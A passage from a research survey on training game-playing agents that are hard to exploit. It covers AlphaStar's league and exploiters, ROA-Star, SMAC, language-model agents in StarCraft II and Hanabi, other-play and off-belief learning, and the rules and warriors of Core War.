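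| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the times a copy joins |

DeepMind wanted to keep the main agents, so they never start over. A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents. After each attempt it goes back to imitating humans, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Both kinds of exploiter may be easy to beat, which does no harm because their purpose is to give the main agents something to learn from.

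Vinyals and colleagues relate the league to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an earlier framework that also builds a population by adding approximate best responses to mixtures of its existing members. Unlike PSRO, the league specifies which opponents each new best response should target.

### Choosing the opponents that matter

Most past players soon become too weak to teach a main agent anything. The league therefore uses what Vinyals and colleagues call prioritized fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how often the agent loses to them. If $A$ is the learning agent and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of frozen players it might face, the probability of playing $B$ is

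$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p.$$

With a larger $p$, the agent plays more of its games against the hardest opponents. For example, if $p = 2$ and the agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives the third column below.

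| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Weight $(1-x)^2$ | Weight $x(1-x)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second weighting that favours evenly matched opponents. The league uses it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, since they learn little from games against a much stronger player.

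The hard weighting makes the biggest difference when one opponent has a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time and always loses to one more. With equal shares, it meets that player in 1% of its games, and learning to beat that player every time would raise its average win rate by only one percentage point. With squared weights, it meets that player in half of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst case instead of the average, though the weighting only covers opponents in the league.

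### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter training runs, using one map and Protoss on both sides. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

The method of choosing opponents affected forgetting more than strength. An agent trained by plain self-play was rated 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of an agent trained on an even mix of self-play and prioritized play. But the lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for the self-play agent and 71% for the agent trained on the mix.

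Human data mattered most. An agent trained without any was rated 149, well below the game's Very Easy computer player at 418. Vinyals and colleagues argue that most of their methods are general, but they acknowledge that imitation only works where there are enough human demonstrations. This limits where the full training method could be used.

They also report three signs that the main agents became more robust during the full training run. The main exploiters did worse against them over time. The main agents improved against held-out opponents, which DeepMind had trained to play 17 hand-picked strategies. Only about 200 of the millions of three-agent cycles consisted entirely of main agents, so the main agents mostly did not beat one another in circles.

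### Grandmaster on the ladder

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), with 16,000 games running at once. DeepMind then entered the main agents on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service. The final version played 30 games with each race, on four maps, against people who had opted in to the experiment. It earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

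AlphaStar's ladder results are strong evidence that it plays well on average, but ladder play barely tests whether an agent is hard to exploit. The service chose AlphaStar's opponents, who generally didn't know whom they were facing because AlphaStar used anonymous accounts. A player who found a weakness could not request more games to exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

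Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost a five-game series to an earlier version of AlphaStar, said in DeepMind's post that he could still spot weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found published replays in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons, normally a defensive weapon, at the opponent's base early in the game. The researchers attribute these losses to AlphaStar's poor scouting.

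DeepMind's hand-picked test strategies had included a cannon rush. So although the main agents improved against the held-out opponents, they could still lose to a good human player using one of the same strategies.

### Better exploiters and repeated games against professionals

Huang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, built a successor to AlphaStar called ROA-Star, short for "robust and opponent-aware". They also retrained AlphaStar's league and, like DeepMind, saw its exploiters become less effective as training went on. DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents had become robust, but Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters had become worse at finding the weaknesses that remained. Late in training, an exploiter that searches freely through all possible strategies has little chance of finding one that works.

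ROA-Star therefore gives most exploiters one of 193 human strategies to follow until their next reset. About 30% of exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and receive a strategy with which it already wins often, so they can find weaknesses in how it controls individual units. Another 50% start from the imitation network and receive a strategy that the main agent plays badly and that the league has therefore hardly explored. The other 20% work as exploiters did in AlphaStar.

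Getting an agent to follow an unfamiliar strategy was difficult. AlphaStar rewarded agents for how closely their buildings and units matched a target list, but they tended to earn this reward by building the common items and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star rewards its exploring agents only up to their first mistake, with an extra incentive to build the item they got wrong. For six rarely used strategies, agents that had built everything else in order then built the last item correctly 50% to 80% of the time, whereas they never did so with AlphaStar's reward.

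The other major change adds a separate network, trained on human games, that estimates what the opponent has hidden behind the fog, including its units, the technologies it is researching and the locations of key buildings. The agent receives this estimate as an input. Every 30 seconds it also earns a reward if the estimate has become more accurate, so it is rewarded for useful scouting long before the game ends. In a test after five days of training, these additions raised AlphaStar's win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent that relied on Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit. Against three other opponents with fixed strategies, the gain was 6 to 10 percentage points.

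After ten days of training with equal computing power, Huang and colleagues matched the two main agents against every saved player from both leagues:

| Main agent | Average win rate | Worst win rate against any player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar (retrained by Tencent) | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The retrained AlphaStar won most of its games but lost almost every game against at least one opponent. DeepMind's original may have been more robust, since it trained for longer and on far more hardware. The comparison also includes ROA-Star's own exploiters, which the retrained AlphaStar's league never trained against.

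The matches against humans came closer to testing exploitability than the ladder had. Three leading Protoss professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses in different ways. Two of the three chose a contract that paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as the players got to know it. The final scores were 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, and won three of the five games.

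Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that beat ROA-Star consistently. That seems right for these 60 games, but ROA-Star's win rate was falling, so the professionals might have done better with more practice. All of the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. A human with 20 attempts is also a much weaker exploiter than a program that can play millions of games against an agent that has stopped learning.

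### The cost of reproducing the league

League training does not always work well at smaller scale. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to follow AlphaStar's method with about a thirtieth of its capacity for processing training data. Their league improved, but in several runs the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league used few unit types. They suspect that the agents did not explore enough.

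To fix this, they started some exploiters from imitation networks trained on particular strategies, and added handwritten rules to teach the main agent basic facts such as which units counter which. The final system, which plays only Zerg on one map, trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors. It won all 24 games against two players in the Master league, the level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

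Even this lower-compute version is beyond most research groups. The savings that later systems report also come partly from doing less. Huang and colleagues say ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar, but by their count its main agent trained for about a quarter as many steps as one of AlphaStar's main agents. Much of the remaining saving comes from training four agents for one race instead of twelve for three.

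### Small battles with scripted opponents

Many results reported for StarCraft come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a much smaller task than the full game. A team of agents fights a single battle, with each agent controlling one soldier or vehicle that sees only its surroundings. The agents don't build a base or run an economy. Their opponent is the game's built-in computer player, which follows a fixed script, so SMAC mainly tests whether agents can cooperate.

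The script is easy to beat, and *StarCraft+* notes that many algorithms win nearly 100% of their battles. It also cites a finding by Ellis and colleagues that two popular algorithms did about as well when each agent could observe only its own identity and the current time step. Agents that can win without seeing the enemy have probably memorized a routine.

To replace the script, *StarCraft+* introduces the StarCraft II Battle Arena (December 2025), which offers two kinds of opponent. In the paired mode, learning algorithms control both teams and keep learning during battle. In the mixed mode, only one team learns, and its opponent in each battle comes from a pool of eight pretrained, frozen agents and the built-in script.

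In the paired mode, win rates rose and fell as each side adjusted to the other, and none of the eight algorithms was best in all of the balanced scenarios. The size of the armies often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With five soldiers against six, even the best algorithm lost almost every battle to the worst one. Win rates were steadier in the mixed mode, as expected with frozen opponents, and the best algorithm averaged a win rate of about 80%.

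*StarCraft+* also set agents from both modes against agents trained only on the script. Both groups had the advantage over the script-trained agents, and the advantage was slightly larger for agents from the paired mode. This supports training against opponents that learn, but it isn't a demanding test of robustness, because the losing agents had only ever faced a script. Nobody trained an exploiter against the winners. The training reward also isn't quite zero-sum, since both teams receive a penalty if neither wins in time, which is meant to stop them from avoiding each other. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore don't strictly apply to the reward that the agents learn from.

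### Language models and coding agents

More recently, researchers have tried general-purpose language models on the full game. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, convert the game state into text and let a model reply with commands. One part of their StarEvolve system proposes a plan, such as building a barracks, another turns it into exact commands, and checking steps send back anything that breaks the rules. The researchers then train the model further on the best moves from games it won.

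The main opponents were built-in computer players at two levels, Harder and VeryHard. A small model with seven billion parameters won 55% of its games at each level. After the extra training, it won 72% at Harder and 73% at VeryHard. Without the planning and checking steps, the model's win rate at VeryHard before that training fell from 55% to less than 2%. Shen and colleagues also had agents play one another, but each pair played only five games per race.

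In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave a language-model coding agent a description of the game, access to it and an empty file. The agent writes a program that then plays without further help from the model. In one session, the agent found that a win had taken so long because its army kept attacking with no record of where the enemy's buildings were, and so wandered around the map. The agent added a systematic search, and the finished program won 14 of its 16 test games.

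The newest models did much better than those just before them. Against Elite, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, while those by its successor, Claude Fable 5, won 59% of their games on average. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games out of 16. At Cheater:Insane, the hardest level at which the computer player gets unfair advantages, Fable 5's programs won no games, and three programs by Astra won 16, 5 and 12.

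Huang and Xiao used held-out maps and random seeds for these tests, but the opponent was the same scripted player that the agents had developed their programs against. Programs that beat one version of the script did not always beat a stronger one. Those that Astra wrote to beat Elite won at most one game in six at Insane, though its best program for Cheater:Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels.

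Beating the built-in players is also a much easier test than those AlphaStar and ROA-Star faced. In 2019, AlphaStar's imitation network already beat the built-in Elite player almost every time in one match-up, but it was still far from Grandmaster level. Both studies show that language models can now help produce competent players, but neither tested its agents against strong humans or against an opponent trained to beat them.

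### What StarCraft II lacks

The main practical problem is that running the games takes a lot of computing power. According to Han and colleagues, AlphaStar's training used about 50,000 processor cores to run 192,000 games at once, in addition to the TPUs. To compare two training methods properly, a researcher would have to repeat such a run several times for each.

Exploitability is also impossible to calculate exactly, and estimating it with trained exploiters takes a lot of compute. In AlphaStar's league, each exploiter used as much hardware as a main agent. The dispute over why those exploiters faded shows how hard it is to interpret a failed attack when nobody has the compute for many more attempts. Researchers have measured how exploitable league-trained agents are in fighting games, but the evidence for StarCraft II comes mostly from results within a league and games against people.

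Outsiders also have little opportunity to attack the best agents. DeepMind published AlphaStar's games, pseudocode and network details, which was enough for Huang and colleagues to find that it had lost to the cannon rush. But training an adversary requires access to the agent, and the AlphaStar paper does not list the trained networks as available. Han and colleagues released the trained parameters of TStarBot-X, which makes it a more practical target, though only in Zerg-against-Zerg games.

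## Hanabi: predicting a partner who shares the goal

Hanabi has no adversary, since its two to five players share a single score. It is relevant here because it isolates the skill of inferring what another agent knows and intends from its actions, which players also need against an opponent. A Hanabi player has to work out why her partner pointed out one card and not another, much as a poker player has to work out why her opponent raised. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*, mainly because it emphasizes this kind of reasoning.

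### The rules, and what a hint can imply

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. Each player holds four or five cards facing outwards, so she sees every hand except her own.

On her turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If she plays a card that isn't the next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, she names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one other player's hand, so hints are always true. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs to play. Good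 players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content.

In an example adapted from the same paper, Ann is about to give a hint, and Ben and Cleo play next. Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack has already reached 2. If Ann points out his 1s, he won't know which to play. If she points out his only red card, he directly learns only its color, but he can work out its number by considering why she used a hint token on it. A red 4 would be no use yet, and he can see that Cleo holds a blue 1 that Ann could have pointed out instead. He concludes that his red card is playable and must be the 1.

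Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cleo that she holds a 2. It is the red 2, which is not yet playable, but the white stack needs a 2, so Cleo will probably think hers is white. Ben sees that Cleo is about to make a mistake, and the only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, which makes Cleo's red 2 playable. Ann's hint was true but gave Cleo a false belief, and the team gets two points from one hint token.

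### Strong teams of identical players

Bard and colleagues set two challenges. In the first, one learning process controls the whole team. They compared three learning programs with hand-coded ones, and the table gives average scores out of 25 for some of them:

| Program | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmartBot | Hand-coded | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
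| WTFWThat | Hand-coded | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learning | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learning | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | Learning | 23.92 | – | – | – |

A learning program came first only in two-player Hanabi. That program, BAD, explicitly tracks what everyone can infer about the cards from the actions so far. With more players, the learning program ACHA fell well short of the best hand-coded program, even after training for 20 billion steps.

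Some hand-coded teams achieve near-perfect scores by using hints as a code that has little to do with their literal content. In a five-player game, each hand has four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations (play or discard one of the four), which a team can number from 0 to 7. Suppose the best recommendations for the other four players are 3, 5, 6 and 1. The player giving the hint adds these numbers, divides by 8 and communicates the remainder, 7, by her choice of hint. The first partner can see the other three hands and works out 5, 6 and 1, so his own number must be 3, the only one that gives a remainder of 7. The other three find their numbers the same way, so all four get a recommendation from a single hint. A program called HatBot works this way, and WTFWThat uses a related code for information about the cards themselves, but neither code works with a partner who doesn't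 know it.

The second challenge is to play with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues took ten separately trained ACHA agents and one Rainbow agent, all of which averaged at least 20 points in two-player games with copies of themselves. When they paired different agents, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored close to zero with every new partner. One ACHA agent used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to indicate which card to play. Such misunderstandings can make a team lose all three lives, which gives a score of 0 under the official rules.

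Separate training runs sometimes produce compatible players. Rainbow agents from different runs learned nearly the same strategy, mostly using rank hints to mean that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which limits the conventions it can use.

### Why opponents are interchangeable and partners are not

In a two-player zero-sum game, separately trained equilibrium policies can safely meet. Suppose one training run finds the Nash equilibrium $(p, q)$ and another finds $(p', q')$, in a game with value $v$. Policy $p$ earns at least $v$ against any opponent, and $q'$ holds any opponent to at most $v$. If the two meet, the result must therefore be

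$$u(p, q') = v.$$

The argument also works approximately. If each policy falls short of its guarantee by at most 0.1, the result is within 0.1 of $v$.

Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In the earlier example of partners who each choose A or B without communicating, the shared scores could be:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player chooses A** | 1 | 0 |
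| **Player chooses B** | 0 | 1 |

The players get a perfect score if both choose A or both choose B, and each outcome is an equilibrium, but a player who chooses A scores 0 with a partner who chooses B. If half of all training runs settle on A and half on B, every agent scores 1 with its own partner and 0.5 on average with a randomly chosen stranger. Hanabi has far more possible conventions, so the chance that two runs agree is much smaller. It also has poor equilibria. If nobody gives informative hints and everyone ignores the hints they receive, no player can improve the score by changing alone.

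Cross-play measures how much a training method depends on private conventions. Researchers train $S$ teams separately and record the average score $J(i, j)$ when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The cross-play score averages over all pairs from different runs:

$$\text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} J(i, j).$$

The self-play score is the average of $J(i, i)$. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores means that agents rely on conventions their new partners don't share. Cross-play is an average over a chosen set of partners, whereas exploitability measures the worst case.

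### Other-play: shuffling the labels

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine for the higher score. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out.

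Other-play trains an agent with a partner that uses the same policy under randomly changed labels. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling and earns 0.9.

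In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so other-play shows each player a different random permutation of them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a convention in which hinting "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This fails under other-play because the partner may see the same hint as "red".

Hu and colleagues trained 12 two-player agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network's design:

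| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with SAD, a strong learning method for Hanabi | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task trains the network to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. This task alone helped more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents acting more on what hints literally reveal.

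Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The sample is small, but the results suggest that cross-play between machines is a useful guide to how well they will play with people.

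Other-play cannot remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One trained agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Someone must also specify the symmetries in advance. The method does not help in the A-or-B game, because randomly swapping the two labels gives every policy the same average of 0.5, so training cannot improve on any of them.

### Off-belief learning: controlling what agents infer

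*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. The agent interprets all past actions as if they came from a partner who acts at random, while planning as if everyone will play well from now on. If a random partner points out a green card, the card is certainly green, but the choice of hint implies nothing more. The agent therefore gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on them, but it looks for no hidden meaning in the hints it receives.

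A small game shows why the agent needs different assumptions about the past and the future. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit and earn the team 1 point. Bob can guess which animal it is or quit. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and quitting earns half a point.

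In self-play, agents learn to use the light as a code. About half the runs learn that "on" means dog and the rest learn that it means cat, so agents from separate runs score either +10 or −10 when paired. An agent trained only to respond best to a random Bob quits at once, because that Bob would guess at random even after seeing the pet. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points, including with partners from separate runs.

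Hu and colleagues then repeat the process. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, so it can infer that a hint probably concerns a useful card. Each further level adds one step of inference. They prove that, for a given starting policy and a fixed degree of randomness in choosing actions, each level has exactly one solution, so separate runs should in principle agree. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi:

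| Agent | With itself | With separate runs of the same method | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Clone Bot learned to imitate people from records of online games. Color Bot is an other-play agent that received extra reward for colour hints early in training.

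The level-1 result shows that a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Conventions add about three more, and the level-4 agents keep nearly all of this gain when paired with partners from separate runs. Other-play did well in cross-play partly because its runs consistently settled on rank hints. When Hu and colleagues biased one agent towards colour hints, its scores with partners fell to about 4.

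Smaller differences in training may matter less. Most cross-play tests pair agents trained with the same code, whereas real partners would come from developers who each wrote their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule to create 11 working versions of other-play for Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the usual test for other-play in Yokai, but all the agents shared one basic learning algorithm and the goal of coordinating with strangers.

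Off-belief learning can still settle on either equilibrium when both players move at once, as in the A-or-B game. Its agents also don't adapt to a partner during a game, which people often do.

### Language models as Hanabi players

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games per team size. When given only the current state of the game and what hints had directly revealed, models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others scored below 10. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

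In a second setting, the game software also listed the colours and ranks each card could still have, and the prompt included strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini improved by 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Almost all the non-reasoning models got worse, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost about 4 points. The best models averaged 15 to 18 points, roughly the lower quartile of 80,699 human games. The scoring was somewhat more lenient than in the Hanabi Challenge, because a team that lost all its lives kept the points it had already earned.

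The supplied deductions may not have caused the improvement. In a separate test, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which included deductions, and 15.4 when Ramesh and colleagues removed the deductions. It reached 16.1 with the prompt that supplied deductions and told it to calculate probabilities. The differences are small and come from one deck, but they suggest the model made little use of the deductions unless told to.

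In a third setting, models had to make their own deductions and keep notes from turn to turn. o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than in the second setting, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. Part of the difficulty of Hanabi for language models is therefore keeping track of the game rather than predicting the partner.

Mixed teams did much better than the early self-play agents had. In the third setting, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Language models may share conventions because they learn from similar human writing. However, players that take most hints literally would also play well with different partners, and the test covered only one pair of models.

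Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on moves that a language model had rated. Its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 in the second setting, within about three points of o4-mini. They then tested it on other tasks, none of which had an adversary. In one, ten agents each name a number and try to make the sum match a hidden target, learning only whether the total is too high or too low. The success rate rose from about 61% to 73% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another. Accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, while the share of competition mathematics problems solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73.3%. They compared the trained model only with the model before training, so the results don't show how much of the gain depended on Hanabi in particular.

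### Whether reading partners helps against opponents

Some skills could plausibly carry over between Hanabi and poker, because both require a player to track what others know and infer hidden cards from their choices. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the ability to model other people's beliefs could also be used to manipulate them, so they at least consider it possible that the skill would transfer to deception.

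Hanabi rewards agents for treating every action as an attempt to help, which does not prepare them to resist deception. Ben played his red card because Ann had no reason to mislead him. If she secretly wanted a low score, the rules would still force her hints to be true, but she could point out his only red card when it was a red 4 that could not yet be played. Ben would infer that the card was playable and play it, and the team would lose a life. Three such hints would end the game with a score of 0. The more readily Ben infers helpful intentions, the better this trick works.

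A level-1 off-belief agent should be much harder to fool in this way because it takes hints literally. Hu and colleagues found that it knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. With honest partners, this caution lowers its score by about three points a game compared with level 4. A saboteur could still waste hints or discard the only 5 of a colour. None of these studies paired an agent with a saboteur.

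Ordinary Hanabi gives agents no practice at detecting sabotage, because all players share the goal. It also always uses the same small deck and a short list of possible moves, so an agent can do well with conventions that are useless elsewhere. But the small scale means that experiments need little computation. Bard and colleagues report that simulating a turn takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so training many agents separately and comparing them is much easier than in StarCraft II.

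Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, come closest to measuring whether skills carry over between cooperative and competitive games. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or a reduced version of Hanabi. The copy trained on tic-tac-toe, a competitive game, also improved at the reduced Hanabi, which is cooperative. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to general skills such as planning over several turns. The model probably did not improve by learning to read intentions, since tic-tac-toe has no hidden information.

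Groups of models then answered mathematics and science questions together. Models trained on competitive games did particularly well when the group debated, and the Hanabi-trained model did particularly well when the group cooperated. This suggests that the benefits of training depend partly on the type of game. But the debaters were trying to find correct answers, not to exploit each other's weaknesses.

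In competitive games, Yuan and colleagues tested their models against search programs or equilibrium policies. These opponents don't adapt to a particular victim, so, as in the Leduc poker experiment, the results show little about how exploitable the models are. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ramesh and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a Hanabi-trained model, and Hu and colleagues left extending off-belief learning to zero-sum games for future work. It appears that no one has tested whether practice at predicting partners makes an agent harder to exploit.

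## Core War: programs that disable other programs

In Core War, two programs share a simulated computer memory, and each tries to make the other crash. People write the programs, called warriors, but cannot intervene once a battle starts. The computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced the game in *Scientific American* in 1984.

A warrior is a policy written as a short program. It can react to what it finds in memory, but it rarely learns anything about its opponent during a battle. Most of the adaptation to opponents happens beforehand, when a person, evolutionary algorithm or language model writes the warrior.

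### How a battle works

The memory, or core, usually has 8,000 cells arranged in a circle, so cell 0 follows cell 7,999. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simplified assembly language (one in which each line is a single elementary machine operation). An instruction can copy a cell, do arithmetic on the numbers in a cell, or jump to another part of the memory. All addresses are relative, so an instruction can refer to the cell three places ahead but not to cell 4,000 by number, and a warrior cannot determine its absolute position.

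The simulator puts the warriors at random positions and then executes one instruction from each in turn. A process is the simulator's current place in a warrior's code. After each instruction, the process moves to the next cell, unless the instruction was a jump. It dies if it reaches a cell that contains only data, which Redcode marks as DAT.

Under the original rules, each warrior had one process and lost when that process died. Later versions added an instruction that starts another process, and a warrior now loses only when all its processes have died. A warrior with many processes is harder to kill, but each process runs more slowly because they share the warrior's turns. If both warriors are still running when time runs out, the battle is a draw.

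### An imp and a bomber

The simplest warrior, Imp, consists of one instruction, `MOV 0 1`, which copies the current cell to the next one. If Imp starts in cell 100, it copies itself to cell 101. Its process then moves to cell 101 and executes the copy, which puts another copy in cell 102. Imp continues around the memory at one cell per turn, overwriting everything in its path.

Dwarf, a simple bomber, takes up four cells. In the version from 1984, it looks like this:

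| Cell | Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `DAT -1` | Stores a number |
| 2 | `ADD #5 -1` | Adds 5 to the number one cell back |
| 3 | `MOV #0 @-2` | Writes a 0 in the cell to which the stored number points |
| 4 | `JMP -2` | Jumps back two cells |

Dwarf's process starts in cell 2, where it raises the stored number from −1 to 4. In cell 3, it writes a 0 four places after cell 1, in cell 5. A 0 counts as data, so any process that reaches cell 5 will die. Then the process jumps back to cell 2, the number becomes 9, and the next 0 falls on cell 10. After 1,600 of these bombs, Dwarf has gone all the way around, and the last one falls on cell 0, just before its own code. Within one lap, Dwarf will hit any warrior that stays in one place and is longer than four cells.

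A battle between Imp and Dwarf usually ends in a draw. When Imp overwrites Dwarf's code, Dwarf's next jump takes its process to a cell that now contains `MOV 0 1`. Dwarf's process keeps running, but it now executes Imp's program, so both processes move through memory as imps.

If two copies of Dwarf meet, each wins about 30% of the time and the other 40% of battles are draws. The result depends on how the two programs line up, because each one bombs only every fifth cell:

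- In a fifth of all placements, neither program's bombs can hit the other.
- In two fifths, each program can hit the other's working code, so whichever does so first wins.
- In the remaining two fifths, one program can hit the other's jump instruction, which is fatal, but the other can hit only the first one's stored number. If that happens first, the number becomes 0, and the damaged program's bombs fall one cell further along from then on, where they always miss. This happens about half of the time.

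Draws therefore make up one fifth plus half of two fifths, or 40%. In some of them, a program keeps running its original code but aims at the wrong cells because its opponent has changed one number.

### Bombing, scanning and replication

Bombers like Dwarf write data into memory without locating the opponent first. Scanners search for the opponent and attack what they find. Replicators copy themselves to other parts of memory and start new processes in the copies.

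Core War players often compare bombers, replicators and scanners to rock, paper and scissors. Replicators tend to survive bombers, because a bomb kills a process in only one copy while the others keep multiplying. Scanners tend to do well against replicators, whose many copies are easy to find. But scanners often lose to bombers, which can be so short that they take a long time to find. Meanwhile, bombs keep falling on the scanner's longer code. Strong warriors usually combine several methods.

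Some early warriors also checked for attacks. Raidar kept a band of 100 marked cells on each side of its code and checked them regularly. If a mark had changed, Raidar copied itself to the far side of the damaged band. Another warrior kept two copies of itself and used the running copy to repair the other. This worked only if the running copy was intact, so a bomb that hit that copy could prevent the repair.

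### Code that an opponent can rewrite

A Core War program can overwrite any of its opponent's instructions, because the simulator doesn't distinguish between code and data. The game's designers chose to allow this, though Dewdney considered adding an instruction that would protect a memory cell until its next execution. Changing the other side's program is the closest a game comes to goal co-option. In StarCraft II, an opponent can hide an army or set a trap, but it can't change the network that chooses the other side's actions.

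A Core War battle bears only a limited resemblance to an attack on a deployed system. Damage lasts only until the end of the battle, since the simulator loads fresh copies of both warriors for the next one. A warrior is only a list of instructions, so although its author wants it to survive, it contains no representation of that goal for an opponent to edit. When a language model writes a warrior, the model stays outside the core, where no opponent can reach it.

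### Warriors from random mutation

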